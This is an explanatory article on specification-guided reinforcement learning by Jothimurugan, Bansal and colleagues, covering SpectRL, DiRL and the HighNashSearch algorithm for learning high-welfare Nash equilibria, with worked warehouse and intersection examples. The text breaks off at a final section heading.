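# Suguman Bansal and co-authors on learning Nash equilibria from logical specifications

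## A robot in a warehouse: learning from one specification, and what several agents add

Reinforcement learning trains a software agent by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment it does not know, usually a simulator, and an algorithm adjusts its behavior based on the results. When several agents with their own goals share an environment, a good result is harder to define, because what works for one agent depends on what the others do. Game theory has a standard for such cases called the Nash equilibrium, which is a set of behaviors, one per agent, from which no agent can gain by changing its own behavior alone.

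In 2022 Kishor Jothimurugan, Suguman Bansal, Osbert Bastani and Rajeev Alur, all at the University of Pennsylvania, published *Specification-Guided Learning of Nash Equilibria with High Social Welfare* at CAV, a conference on computer-aided verification. The paper presents a method that searches for equilibria of this kind, giving priority to those in which the agents do well on average. Users write a logical formula for each agent, whereas most earlier methods use numerical rewards. Bansal was then a postdoctoral fellow in Alur's group, and has been an assistant professor at Georgia Tech since January 2023, according to her CV.

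The multi-agent method builds on earlier single-agent work by the same four people, so this section starts with one robot.

### Why replace rewards

The standard model of the environment is a Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, a distribution over starting states and, for every state and action, the probability of landing in each possible next state. The learning algorithm does not know those probabilities. It can reset the simulator, take a step and look at where the agent ended up. From this it has to produce a policy, a rule that maps states to actions. Traditionally the user conveys the task through a reward function r(s, a), which attaches a number to each state and action, and the algorithm looks for the policy π with the highest expected total

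J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ],

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes late rewards count for less.

Someone has to write the reward function r. In *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, an article for *Communications of the ACM*, Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2026) describe the choices this involves for a robot that carries boxes around a warehouse. The designer must decide whether to reward the robot after each box or after several, and how heavily to penalize a collision. If the reward is all about avoiding obstacles, the robot may learn never to move, and if it is mostly about delivery, the robot may take dangerous shortcuts. The researchers attribute these difficulties to the fact that a reward function must both define the task and supply the hints that help the robot learn it.

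A plain reward function has no memory either. Suppose the robot must visit a shelf, return to its starting point and then go somewhere else. When it is halfway along the corridor, the direction it should move depends on whether it has already visited the shelf, but r(s, a) depends only on the current state and action. One known fix is the reward machine, a finite automaton that assigns rewards based on what has happened so far in a run.

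Bansal argued for specifications in a 2022 keynote paper that she wrote alone, also titled *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. She writes that encoding a long task as a reward "can be highly non-intuitive", and that a poor encoding can hurt both the learning and the correctness of the resulting policy. She also argues that logical specifications make testing and verification easier, so that people can evaluate a learned policy rigorously. An outsider can check the claim that a policy satisfies a formula in nine runs out of ten, whereas a total reward of 412 means little to anyone who did not design the reward function. Bansal adds that a reward function belongs to one particular set of states and actions, while a formula over named propositions carries over to any environment that has labels for them.

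Specifications help when a task has several parts. The 2026 article concedes that they add little when the task is simply to reach one region that is hard to get to, because a reward expresses that task just as well.

### The SpectRL language

The formulas in this line of work come from SpectRL, a specification language that Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2019), in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, introduced before Bansal joined them. Its smallest pieces are predicates, yes-or-no tests on a single state. "Reach x" is true when the robot is within distance 1 of the point x, and "avoid O" is true when the robot is outside the region O. Users can define other tests, provided a program can evaluate them in any state, and can join tests with "and" and "or". On top of the predicates sits a short grammar:

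φ ::= achieve b | φ₁ ensuring b | φ₁; φ₂ | φ₁ or φ₂

Here b is a predicate and each φ is a specification, a formula that is either true or false of a whole run of the system. The four constructs have these meanings:

- *achieve b*: at some point the run reaches a state in which b holds.
- *φ₁ ensuring b*: the run satisfies φ₁, and b holds in every state along the way.
- *φ₁; φ₂*: the run splits into two stretches, of which the earlier satisfies φ₁ and the later satisfies φ₂.
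- *φ₁ or φ₂*: the run satisfies at least one of the two.

"Achieve" and "ensuring" correspond to "eventually" and "always" in temporal logic, the family of logics for events over time. SpectRL is much smaller than linear temporal logic, the best-known of these logics. Linear temporal logic describes infinite runs and can require, for example, that a robot keep returning to monitor an area forever. SpectRL works over finite runs and has no formula for that requirement.

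Fixing the horizon at H steps allows an exact translation of the formula into a reward of 1 at the end of every successful run and 0 otherwise. A policy that maximizes this reward also maximizes the probability of success. No such general translation exists for infinite-horizon specifications when the environment is unknown. The exact reward is sparse, however, so the robot gets no feedback until it happens to complete the entire task.

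### The easier corner

The four authors have told the same story several times with slightly different maps. The smallest map has nine rooms in a three-by-three grid. The robot starts in the bottom-left room, A, and its final goal B is the top-right room. On the way it must visit one of the two remaining corners, either C₁ at the top left or C₂ at the bottom right, and it must never touch an obstacle O, which lies on the left side between A and C₁. In SpectRL:

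((achieve reach C₁ or achieve reach C₂); achieve reach B) ensuring avoid O

The way from A to C₂ is clear, while the way to C₁ has the obstacle on it. But walls block the direct route from C₂ to B, so the sensible plan goes through C₁. The robot has to discover this because the formula doesn't describe the building's layout.

Suppose a tool compiles the formula into a reward with partial credit for intermediate goals. Both corners earn about the same credit, since the formula treats them alike. Early in training, the robot reaches C₂ by chance more often because no obstacle is in the way, and the algorithm reinforces the actions that led there. Soon the robot reaches C₂ reliably, but it has no direct path from there to B. A small change of policy toward C₁ would at first lose the credit the robot already collects, so the algorithm tends not to make it. Bansal attributes the failure to the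 "inherent greedy nature" of reinforcement learning algorithms. With enough exploration, a learner might still get back out of C₂, but most did not in the experiments described below.

### How DiRL finds the other one

*Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, NeurIPS 2021) presents DiRL, short for Dijkstra-guided reinforcement learning. DiRL first turns the formula into an abstract graph, a directed graph without cycles whose vertices are subgoals and whose edges are subtasks with safety conditions.

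The algorithm builds the graph by following the grammar. For "achieve b", it creates two vertices with one edge between them. For "ensuring b", it keeps the graph as it is but rules out, on every edge, any stretch of a run that leaves b. For a sequence, it draws edges from the final vertices of the first graph to the subgoals that come first in the second. For "or", it merges the two starting vertices. The warehouse formula gives four vertices (A, C₁, C₂, B) and four edges, all with the condition "avoid O". The graph has at most one more vertex than the formula has operators, so it stays small. A run satisfies the formula exactly when it follows some path through the graph to a final vertex. Other researchers still use the construction. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (2025), for example, poses its tasks in SpectRL and solves them through abstract graphs.

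DiRL then trains a separate policy for each edge it needs. If the policy for edge e succeeds with probability P(e), the edge gets the length −log P(e). Adding lengths along a path is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the shortest path is the chain of subtasks with the highest product of success rates. DiRL finds this path with Dijkstra's algorithm, which always continues from the unprocessed vertex nearest the start, and it trains a policy for an edge only when the search needs that edge's length.

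Some invented numbers show how this plays out in the warehouse:

| Edge | Success rate after training | Cost (−ln) |
|---|---|---|
| A → C₂ | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| A → C₁ | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| C₂ → B | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| C₁ → B | 0.90 | 0.11 |

DiRL first trains the two edges out of A. The nearest vertex is now C₂, so DiRL tries the wrong corner first, just as the greedy learner does. It trains C₂ → B, gets a policy that nearly always fails, and records B at a total distance of 3.05. C₁, at 0.22, is closer than B, so DiRL trains C₁ → B next and finds B at a distance of 0.33. B is now the nearest vertex left, and the search stops. The robot will go through C₁, with a success rate of 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. DiRL recovers from trying C₂ first because it doesn't commit to a corner until it knows the distance of the whole path.

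To train a policy for C₁ → B, the algorithm needs states inside C₁ to start from. A robot that comes around the obstacle may always enter C₁ at one particular spot, and a policy trained from other spots may then fail. DiRL therefore runs the policies it has already trained along the best path to C₁, collects the states in which the robot arrives, and trains the policy for the next edge from that distribution. If the final plan uses that edge, the robot starts it from the same distribution of states it trained on.

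This requires a simulator that can restart from any state it has visited, which a physical robot usually cannot do. Jothimurugan and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest running the learned policies from the beginning each time until the robot reaches the subgoal, which works but takes more steps.

They also prove that if the chosen path has cost c, the combined policy satisfies the specification with probability at least exp(−c), which is 0.72 in the example. The probability may be higher because a run can also succeed in a way the plan did not include. The policy is not guaranteed to be optimal, though. Dijkstra's algorithm is exact when edge costs are fixed, but here the cost of an edge depends on where the robot enters the subgoal, which depends on the path it took. DiRL also commits to a single path, so it cannot send the robot one way from the left half of a room and another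 way from the right half, even where that would be better.

DiRL still trains each edge policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and a shaped reward. It builds the reward automatically from numerical versions of the predicates (for "reach x", one minus the distance to x) plus a penalty for leaving the safe region. The user does have to supply a sensible distance measure for each predicate, which is easy for positions on a map but may be much harder for other kinds of state.

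### The 2021 comparison

Jothimurugan and colleagues compared DiRL with the leading methods of 2021, including the original SpectRL tool, which compiles a formula into one shaped reward; a similar tool for another temporal logic, TLTL; two families of algorithms based on reward machines (QRM and HRM); and R-AVI, a hierarchical method that also plans over subgoals.

In the nine rooms, most methods handled simple tasks, such as reaching either of two corners. When the task was to reach a corner and then B, every baseline failed except R-AVI, which succeeded only in the version without obstacles. A larger environment had sixteen rooms and five specifications of growing length, from half a "segment" (reach one of two corners) to four segments in a row, each with a similar choice of corners. No baseline got beyond a single segment. DiRL learned good policies for all five specifications, even when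 some of the doors were closed, and the number of simulation steps grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges in the abstract graph. This is the growth one would hope for if each subtask takes about the same number of steps to learn.

The third environment was a simulated robot arm that had to approach a block, grip it, lift it and carry it to a target. Its state has 25 dimensions, compared with two for the rooms. DiRL again outperformed the other methods, and on these tasks it needed fewer than 400,000 steps, according to a later tutorial by Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*.

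The comparison looks reasonably fair. The authors gave the baselines longer episodes to compensate for DiRL's training on short subtasks, and they averaged over ten runs for the rooms and five for the arm. But they wrote the TLTL implementation themselves and encoded the reward machines by hand, and the room tasks involve the kind of choice DiRL was built to handle. The results are therefore good evidence that planning over the formula helps when a task has many parts and some of the choices are traps. They are much weaker evidence about other tasks, and they don't show how DiRL compares with methods published since.

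### A second robot

If a second robot with its own specification is added to the warehouse, the first robot's chance of getting from C₁ to B depends on whether the second is standing in the doorway. An edge therefore has a definite success rate only for a given behavior of the second robot. Standing in the doorway may also help the second robot satisfy its own specification.

The 2022 paper models such situations as a Markov game. It has n agents, a finite set of states, a finite set of actions for each agent, a fixed starting state and a horizon of H steps. At every step all agents act at once, and the next state depends, with some chance, on all their actions together. (The finite sets are a step back from DiRL, which handles continuous positions and speeds.) A policy for one agent may take into account everything that has happened so far in the run, and a joint policy π is one policy for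 every agent, taken together. Each agent i has a SpectRL specification φᵢ, and Jothimurugan and colleagues define its score as the probability that a run under π satisfies it:

Jᵢ(π) = Pr[ the run satisfies φᵢ ]

Social welfare is the average of the scores:

welfare(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ Jᵢ(π)

A joint policy is an ε-Nash equilibrium if no agent can raise its own score by more than ε by changing its policy alone. In symbols, for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ′,

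Jᵢ(π) ≥ Jᵢ(π₋ᵢ, πᵢ′) − ε,

where (π₋ᵢ, πᵢ′) means that agent i switches to πᵢ′ and everyone else carries on as before.

Suppose ε is 0.10 and two robots follow a joint policy that gives the first a score of 0.90 and the second a score of 0.60, for a welfare of 0.75. The first robot can't improve its score by deviating. The second could raise its score to at most 0.68 if the first robot's policy stayed the same. That gain of 0.08 is within the tolerance, so the joint policy is an ε-Nash equilibrium. If the second robot could reach 0.72 instead, its gain would be 0.12 and the joint policy would fail, because an ε-Nash equilibrium requires that no agent can gain more than ε by deviating.

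Suppose a second joint policy gives both robots a score of 0.70, for a welfare of 0.70, and neither can gain by deviating from it. If the robot that gains by deviating from the first policy can reach only 0.68, the first policy is the better answer because it passes the test and has higher welfare. If that robot can reach 0.72, the first policy fails the test and the second is the better answer. Because welfare is an average, it doesn't reflect how evenly the scores are distributed, so the unequal policy is chosen over the equal one whenever it is stable enough to pass.

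The four authors want to find a joint policy with the highest welfare among all ε-Nash equilibria, without knowing the transition probabilities. As with DiRL, the algorithm has only a simulator that can restart from states it has already visited. Some earlier researchers had learned Nash equilibria from rewards but settled for any equilibrium they could find. Others had computed equilibria with high welfare from temporal specifications, but they knew the transition probabilities in advance. Work on learning from specifications with several agents had mostly dealt with teams that share one goal. To the authors' knowledge, nobody had studied the combination in a learning setting, except in games that last a single step.

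DiRL has to be adapted for several robots. It can train them to cooperate by treating them as one robot with one combined specification, but this doesn't ensure that each robot would stick to its part if it were free to choose. It may also be impossible to satisfy every robot's specification. In the paper's example, four cars at an intersection have conflicting goals, so the algorithm has to try different groups of cars to satisfy, merging the abstract graphs of the cars in each group into a product abstract graph.

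## Four cars at an intersection: finding joint policies with high welfare

A blue, a green and an orange car drive toward an intersection from the east, with blue in front. A black car comes from the north. At every step each car either moves forward one position or stays where it is. In the experiments, a car that tries to move succeeds with probability 0.95 and otherwise stays put. Jothimurugan and colleagues give the cars these specifications:

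- Black: cross the intersection before the green and orange cars.
- Blue: cross before the black car, and stay a car length ahead of green and orange.
- Green: cross before the black car.
- Orange: cross before the black car.

All four must also avoid collisions.

SpectRL has no operator for "before", but it can express these goals anyway, because a single state contains the positions of all the cars. For the black car the formula amounts to

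achieve (black is across, green is not and orange is not) ensuring no collision

A run can reach such a state only if black crossed ahead of the other two.

Black and green can't both succeed, since each has to cross before the other, and the same is true of black and orange. So at most three cars can succeed, and only if black fails. The black car waits, the other three cross, and welfare is 0.75, ignoring the occasional failed move.

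That plan isn't an equilibrium. Blue has to keep a car length between itself and the cars behind it, which leaves a gap. The black car can satisfy its own specification by driving into the gap and crossing before green and orange. The other cars can't prevent this, so HighNashSearch, the full algorithm in the 2022 paper, rejects the plan. As Jothimurugan and colleagues explain in an earlier workshop version, it instead finds a joint policy in which blue crosses first, then black, while green and orange fail. This gives a welfare of 0.5, and the researchers measured an average of 0.49 over ten runs.

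A traffic authority that controlled every car would still choose the plan worth 0.75. The equilibrium condition matters when each car has its own owner, who could reprogram it.

### What earlier methods left undone

Some methods, such as Hu and Wellman's Nash Q-learning, are designed to find an equilibrium, no matter which one. But Jothimurugan and colleagues have in mind a social planner who cares which equilibrium the agents reach. Other learning methods were designed to find weaker kinds of equilibrium, or handled only two agents with exactly opposed interests.

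The four cars have no shared goal, so methods for teams with a shared goal don't fit them. One of these methods accepts several formulas at once, but the agents still work on them as a group.

Planning tools such as PRISM-games came closer, but they need the transition probabilities as input. For the intersection, someone would have to supply the figure of 0.95, whereas a learning algorithm has to learn it by moving cars in the simulator. The work on single-step games covered only two players and also assumed the transitions were known.

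Even without learning, deciding whether an equilibrium exists is NP-complete in deterministic games where each agent only has to reach a target, so an efficient general method would also solve many other hard problems efficiently. HighNashSearch uses the specifications to pick out a limited set of candidate joint policies instead of searching all of them.

### Merging the graphs

HighNashSearch has two phases. In the search phase it trains candidate joint policies and ranks them by welfare. It then goes down the list and returns the first candidate that passes the equilibrium check.

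The search phase first turns each car's specification into an abstract graph, as in DiRL. Each graph has one vertex for "not done", one for "done", and an edge between them. The algorithm then goes through every possible group of cars. The cars in a group are its active agents, and the algorithm trains policies for that group to satisfy only their specifications.

For each group, the algorithm merges the members' graphs into a product abstract graph. Each vertex records how far each active agent has got. An edge advances at least one of them and leaves the others where they are. A path is complete when it reaches a vertex where all the active agents have finished.

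The product for black and blue has four vertices: neither car done, only blue done, only black done, and both done. Jothimurugan and colleagues draw five edges between them, each with safety conditions for both cars:

| Edge | Condition on the black car | Condition on the blue car |
|---|---|---|
| neither → only blue | stay safe for its next edge | stay safe on its own edge |
| neither → only black | stay safe on its own edge | stay safe for its next edge |
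| neither → both | stay safe on its own edge | stay safe on its own edge |
| only blue → both | stay safe on its own edge | stay safe after finishing |
| only black → both | stay safe after finishing | stay safe on its own edge |

An agent that is waiting, or that reaches its subgoal before the others on the same edge, has to respect the conditions of every edge it might take next. Otherwise the run could already have broken a rule by the time the next edge begins. For the two cars, all five rows give the same rule: neither car collides, and blue keeps its distance from green and orange. The rows would differ for a robot that must avoid a wet floor only until it has picked up a box.

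The researchers prove that any run completing a path through the product satisfies the specifications of all the active agents, but they don't prove the converse. A waiting agent may have to respect a condition on an edge it never takes, so the product can be stricter than the specifications.

Three paths lead from "neither" to "both". On one, blue finishes first and then black. On another, both cars advance along a single edge, though they needn't finish at the same moment. On the third, black finishes first. This path is a dead end, because once black has crossed, no later state can have blue across and black not across. The graph doesn't show this because it is built from the formulas, which don't specify whether cars can reverse. The algorithm still trains policies for this path, much as DiRL tried the wrong corner of the warehouse.

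### Why it needs every group

If the algorithm built only the product graph for all four cars, no run could complete a path through it, because the cars' goals conflict. At some point along every path, training would produce no successes. Leaving out the black car gives a group whose members can all succeed. Leaving out the green and orange cars gives another, and the final answer comes from that group.

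Four cars form 15 non-empty groups. Six of these include the black car together with the green or orange one, so their members can't all succeed. The algorithm doesn't detect such conflicts in advance, so it trains policies for these groups too. Jothimurugan and colleagues suggest that domain knowledge could shrink the search.

### From edges to a ranked list

For every edge of every product, the algorithm trains one joint policy with Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each state. The reward is 1 if the run achieves the edge and 0 otherwise. A single learner chooses the actions of all the agents, including those outside the active group. With four cars and two actions each, there are 16 joint actions.

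When the active agents are blue, green and orange, this learner also controls the black car, and it does best to leave that car parked. Training does not account for what the black car could gain by moving, so the candidates from the search phase are usually not equilibria.

Each edge policy also needs states to start from. The algorithm processes the vertices in topological order, so it handles a vertex only after all the vertices with edges leading into it. By then it has trained every policy that leads there and can record the states in which successful runs arrive. If several edges lead into a vertex, it averages their distributions of arrival states.

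For the group of blue, green and orange cars, one vertex represents the stage at which blue and green are done but orange isn't. Runs can reach it from "only blue done", from "only green done", or directly from the start if both cars advance at once. The policy for the last edge, on which orange finishes, trains on an equal mix of arrivals from these three routes.

The algorithm then chains the edge policies along each complete path into a path policy. A path policy follows its first edge policy until the run achieves that edge, then switches to the second, and so on. It only has to store which edge it is on. Since many paths share the same edges, the algorithm gets a policy for every path without training each one separately.

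Finally, the algorithm simulates each path policy many times, counts how often each agent's specification holds, and averages the results to estimate welfare. The estimate covers all the agents, so a candidate trained only for green and orange scores higher if blue also happens to succeed. The algorithm then sorts the candidates from highest to lowest estimated welfare.

In the four-car example, the plan with the black car parked has the highest score, about 0.75. The group of blue, green and orange cars has 13 complete paths, so the list may contain several versions of nearly the same plan. The check would have to reject each of them before the search could reach a plan with a score of 0.5.

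### How this differs from DiRL

Both algorithms split a specification into edges, train a policy for each edge and chain the results. They differ in most of the other choices:

| | DiRL | Search phase of HighNashSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Graphs | one, for one specification | one product for every group of active agents |
| Edges trained | those the search needs | all of them |
| Order of vertices | nearest to the start first | topological |
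| Start states for training | arrivals along the best path so far | average over all incoming edges |
| Measure of quality | product of the edge success rates | welfare over whole simulated runs |
| Result | one path policy | a ranked list with a policy for every complete path |

DiRL can stop at the first final vertex it processes because it plans for a single robot, and no other agent can deviate from the plan. HighNashSearch may have to reject its best candidate, so it needs others to try. If the search phase returned only the policy with the highest welfare, HighNashSearch would reject that policy in the intersection example because of the black car's deviation, and it would find no equilibrium.

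DiRL's shortest-path search wouldn't carry over easily either, because welfare includes the scores of agents outside the active group and doesn't break down into a weight for each edge. So the algorithm builds every path policy and measures its welfare.

Jothimurugan and colleagues designed DiRL to train each edge policy on the start states it will meet in use. HighNashSearch loses this match because it averages start states over the many paths that share an edge policy, and any one path may bring the agents to states that were rare in training. The loss is probably small in a finite environment, because a Q-table stores a separate choice for each state. Performance might drop more with a neural network, which has to generalize across states.

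The algorithm also ranks only the candidates it has built. The first to pass the check has the highest estimated welfare among those that would pass, but a better equilibrium may exist outside the list, as happens in one variant of the intersection example.

### The size of the search

A deterministic joint policy fixes one joint action for every possible history of the game. With |A| joint actions, |S| states and a horizon of H steps, the number of such policies is at least on the order of

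|A|^(|S|^(H−1)).

For 16 joint actions, ten states and only four steps, this gives 16 to the power of 1,000, a number with more than 1,200 digits, so listing all joint policies is infeasible even for toy problems.

The number of edge policies is far smaller. If |φ| is the size of the largest specification, each agent's abstract graph has on the order of |φ|² edges. Adding up the products for all groups of n agents gives a bound of

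(|φ|² + 1)ⁿ,

up to constant factors. The cars' formulas have two operators each, so with |φ| = 2 and n = 4 the bound is 5⁴ = 625. The actual number is 175, because each car's graph has a single edge. A fifth car with an equally simple specification would raise it to 781. Longer specifications make a bigger difference: for four agents with specifications of size 5, the bound is already about 457,000.

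The number of paths can grow much faster. Jothimurugan and colleagues first count paths on which one agent advances at a time. Such a path has at most n|φ| edges, with at most n|φ| choices at each step, so there are at most (n|φ|)^(n|φ|) of them. Merging neighboring steps into simultaneous ones multiplies this by at most the same factor again. For the product of all four cars, the bound is 8⁸ × 8⁸, or about 280 trillion. That is extremely loose, since this product really has 75 complete paths, and all 15 groups together have 149. But for longer specifications the growth is real. Over all groups the bound is

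2^O(n|φ| log(n|φ|)),

which is exponential in both the number of agents and the length of their specifications. Training by edge saves the algorithm from training each path separately, but it still has to simulate every path policy to estimate its welfare.

The numbers of edges and paths do not depend on the number of states or the horizon. A longer road would leave the four cars with the same 175 edge policies and 149 path policies, but it could make each edge policy harder to learn. The user sets a fixed number of training steps per edge, and Q-learning generally needs more steps in a larger environment.

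## One car deviates: checking that a joint policy is an equilibrium

In the plan at the top of the list, the black car stays parked and scores 0. If its owner reprograms it to take the gap behind the blue car, it usually succeeds.

How much the black car gains depends on what the other cars do next. If they did not react, an agent could gain from a deviation like this one in many plans where somebody fails. Jothimurugan and colleagues therefore let the other agents respond. HighNashSearch computes how well a deviator could still do if all the others did their best to stop it, and rejects the plan if the deviator would gain too much.

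### Punishment strategies

For every pair of agents i and j, the algorithm computes a punishment strategy τᵢⱼ, which agent i follows if agent j is the first to deviate. With four cars, there are 12 of these strategies. In the combined policy, written π ⋈ τ, each agent follows its part of π as long as everyone's actions match π. After the first mismatch, the other agents switch to their punishment strategies against whoever deviated first, and they never switch back. If two agents deviate at the same step, a fixed rule determines which of them counts as the first.

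Deviations are easy to spot because π prescribes exactly one action for each car, but the cars have to see each other's actions as well as their positions. A car that tries to move stays put 5% of the time, so a car that should have moved and didn't may still have followed π.

The punishers always respond one step late because all cars act at once. The deviator can also choose when to deviate. Until the black car deviates, the other three must follow the plan, including the part where the blue car leaves a gap.

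If only the black car deviates, the punishments against blue, green and orange never come into play. Changing them makes no difference to what the black car can get. The algorithm can therefore look for the best punishment against each car separately, with no trade-offs between them. Write τ[j] for all the punishment strategies aimed at agent j. The deviation score of j is

devⱼ(π) = min over τ[j] of max over πⱼ′ of Jⱼ((π ⋈ τ)₋ⱼ, πⱼ′).

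The inner maximum is the best that agent j can do against a given set of punishments, and the outer minimum is the lowest value of that maximum over all sets of punishments.

The punishments don't change anyone's score while all agents follow π. So some set of punishments turns π into an ε-Nash equilibrium exactly when devⱼ(π) ≤ Jⱼ(π) + ε for every agent j. The condition is necessary because no punishments can keep an agent's score within that limit if the best ones can't. The plan with the black car parked fails this condition.

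### Turning the check into a zero-sum game

Computing a deviation score means solving a zero-sum game, in which the deviator and the coalition of everyone else have opposite aims. Standard algorithms for such games require rewards at each step and a coalition that can act freely from the start. Here, the score is instead the probability of satisfying a formula, and the coalition has to follow π until someone deviates.

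A reward machine deals with the formula. The blue car's machine has three states: waiting, succeeded and failed. It pays +1 whenever it enters "succeeded", −1 whenever it leaves, and 0 otherwise. Suppose blue crosses first but then lets green come up right behind it, which breaks its distance rule:

| What happens | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Blue approaches the intersection | waiting → waiting | 0 |
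| Blue crosses before black | waiting → succeeded | +1 |
| Green closes the gap | succeeded → failed | −1 |

The total is 0, which is correct because the run as a whole violates the specification. For any SpectRL formula, the rewards add up to 1 if the run satisfies it and to 0 if it doesn't, so the expected total equals the agent's score. The game runs for one extra step so that the machine can read the final state. A formula of size |φ| can need a machine with up to about 2^|φ| states.

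To handle the coalition, Jothimurugan and colleagues build a product game. Each state consists of the environment state, the path policy's current edge, the state of the deviator's reward machine, and a flag for whether the deviator has deviated yet. While the flag is off, the coalition's choices have no effect and the game plays π for it. Once the flag is on, the coalition's choices count. This makes it an ordinary zero-sum game, whose value is the deviation score. With |S| environment states, |M| memory states in the policy and |Q| states in the reward machine, the product has at most 2|S||M||Q| states.

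With more than two agents, the reduction seems to need punishers that share a source of randomness or punishments that don't rely on chance, a condition the paper doesn't discuss. The coalition is a single player in the product game, so its members can randomize together, but the definition of a punishment strategy has each agent randomize on its own. Suppose a deviator picks one of two doors and fails only if both punishers are standing at that door. If the punishers share a coin flip that the deviator can't see, they always stand at the same door and stop the deviator half the time. If each flips its own coin, they stop the deviator only a quarter of the time. The computed deviation score would be 0.50 when the true one is 0.75. With two agents there is only one punisher, so the problem doesn't arise.

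### Estimating the game and running the test

The algorithm doesn't know the transition probabilities, so it estimates them first. Starting from the initial state, it tries every joint action K times and counts where the game ends up. It adds each new state to a queue and repeats the procedure there until the queue is empty. This breadth-first search requires a simulator that can restart from any state already seen. Other methods work without restarts but need somewhat more samples. HighNashSearch runs the search once and reuses the estimated model for every candidate and every possible deviator.

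The algorithm then solves each product game by value iteration, working backward from the last step. At each state the two players choose at the same time, so the algorithm uses a linear program to solve a small matrix game. For the black car, the matrix has two rows for its own actions and eight columns for the combined actions of the others. The solution gives an estimated deviation score, estⱼ, and the corresponding punishment strategies.

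A candidate passes if, for every agent,

estⱼ ≤ Jⱼ(π) + ε − δ,

where δ is an allowance for errors in the estimated model. The experiments used ε = 0.06 and δ = 0.01, so an agent's estimated deviation score may be at most 0.05 above its ordinary score. The deviation scores in these examples are invented:

| Agent | Score under π | Estimated deviation score | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
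| Black car, parked | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.05 | fails |
| Car that nearly always succeeds | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.03 | passes |
| Robot 1 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.65 | passes |
| Robot 2 | 0.60 | 0.655 | 0.65 | fails |

An agent with a score of at least 0.95 always passes, because no deviation can raise its score above 1. The test matters for agents that often fail, such as green and orange in the equilibrium the algorithm finds at the intersection. Both score about 0, so the estimates have to show that neither can score above roughly 0.05 by deviating.

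Robot 2's estimated gain is 0.055, which is within ε, but the true gain could be as high as 0.065, so the test rejects the joint policy. If the estimates are accurate to within δ, true gains of up to 0.04 always pass and gains above 0.06 always fail. In between, the result depends on the estimation error.

### The guarantee

The proof that the test is sound takes three steps. Suppose the estimates are accurate to within δ and the algorithm returns π with punishments τ. Then for every agent j:

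1. Against these punishments, the best deviation gives j a score of at most estⱼ + δ.
2. Since π passed the test, estⱼ + δ ≤ Jⱼ(π) + ε.
3. The punishments don't affect a run without deviations, so Jⱼ(π) is also j's score under the combined policy.

So no agent can gain more than ε by deviating. With enough samples, the estimates are accurate for all candidates and all agents at once with probability at least 1 − p, where the user chooses p. Testing hundreds of candidates doesn't raise the risk of a false pass, because they all share one model. The proof assumes Jⱼ(π) is known exactly, but the search phase only estimates it from simulated runs.

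HighNashSearch guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − p, a joint policy it returns is an ε-Nash equilibrium. The algorithm may still miss an equilibrium that exists, and the one it finds may not have the highest possible welfare. "No ε-NE found" means only that no candidate on the list passed.

The guarantee also depends on the finite sets of states and actions, fixed horizon and restartable simulator described earlier. All agents must see the full state and everyone's actions, which would be hard to meet as a requirement on a real road.

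### How many samples the proof needs

In the extended version of the paper, Jothimurugan and colleagues give the number of samples for each state and joint action as

K = (2|S|²|M|²|Q|²H⁴ / δ²) · ln(2|S|²|A| / p), rounded up.

Suppose the toy game with 10 states, 2 memory states and 3 machine states has four joint actions and a horizon of 5 steps. With δ = 0.01 and p = 0.05, the first factor is 45 billion and the logarithm is about 9.7. K is therefore about 436 billion, while the experiments used K = 1,000.

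In this toy game, the proof requires every estimated transition probability to be within about 0.0000033 of the true one. By the same inequality, 1,000 samples only ensure an accuracy of about 0.07. With that accuracy, the proof only guarantees deviation scores to within about 209, on a scale from 0 to 1. So the theorem doesn't cover the experiments, even though the code runs the same test.

The bound is very pessimistic because it assumes that the errors at all states add up in the worst possible way. After 1,000 attempted moves, the estimate of a 0.95 success rate has a standard error of about 0.007, and errors at different states partly cancel out. The estimates may well be accurate enough to distinguish a deviation score of 0.85 from one of 0.05. They are less convincing when a gain is close to the limit and an allowance of 0.01 is supposed to decide the result. The evidence that the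 returned policies are equilibria is therefore experimental, from a separate search for profitable deviations that found almost none.

The formulas are also inconsistent. The theorem on sample size has |Q|⁴ in both the published and extended versions, but the expression for K and its proof give |Q|². This is harmless because the theorem states an upper bound, and |Q|⁴ only makes it looser. In the complexity section, Jothimurugan and colleagues also divide by δ where the theorem divides by δ². That looks like a typo, and it understates the number of samples by a factor of 100 when δ is 0.01.

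### Why the run has to end

Without a fixed horizon, no algorithm can offer this kind of guarantee for specifications in general, even with a single agent. Under the standard used here, "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, an algorithm must get within a chosen distance of the best policy, with a chosen probability, after a number of samples that doesn't depend on the unknown transition probabilities. In their 2025 tutorial, Jothimurugan and colleagues explain the problem with two nearly identical environments, which a robot and two doors can illustrate.

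The robot starts at door 1. It can wait there or walk to door 2, but it can't come back. Its task is to get through either door eventually. In building A, door 1 never opens and door 2 opens with probability one in a million at each step. In building B, it is the other way around. Since there is no deadline, the right policy for each building succeeds with probability 1.

A learner that tries each door 1,000 times will almost certainly see no door open in either building, so it gets the same data and returns the same policy for both. Waiting forever at door 1 always fails in building A, and going straight to door 2 always fails in building B. Flipping a coin to choose between them scores one half in each. More samples don't help, because the probability of a door opening could always be smaller.

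With a deadline of 100 steps, even the best policy succeeds only about once in 10,000 runs, so choosing the wrong door barely lowers the chance of success. Bansal reports the same impossibility for safety specifications, which require that something bad never happens, and cites a proof from her joint work with the other three.

The impossibility carries over to several agents, because with one agent an ε-Nash equilibrium is a policy within ε of the best. A method like HighNashSearch could stay sound by returning nothing for the two buildings, but then it wouldn't solve the task. Extra knowledge can help. For example, if the user knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001, the learner can work out how long to watch a door.

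### Is a Nash equilibrium the right thing to check?

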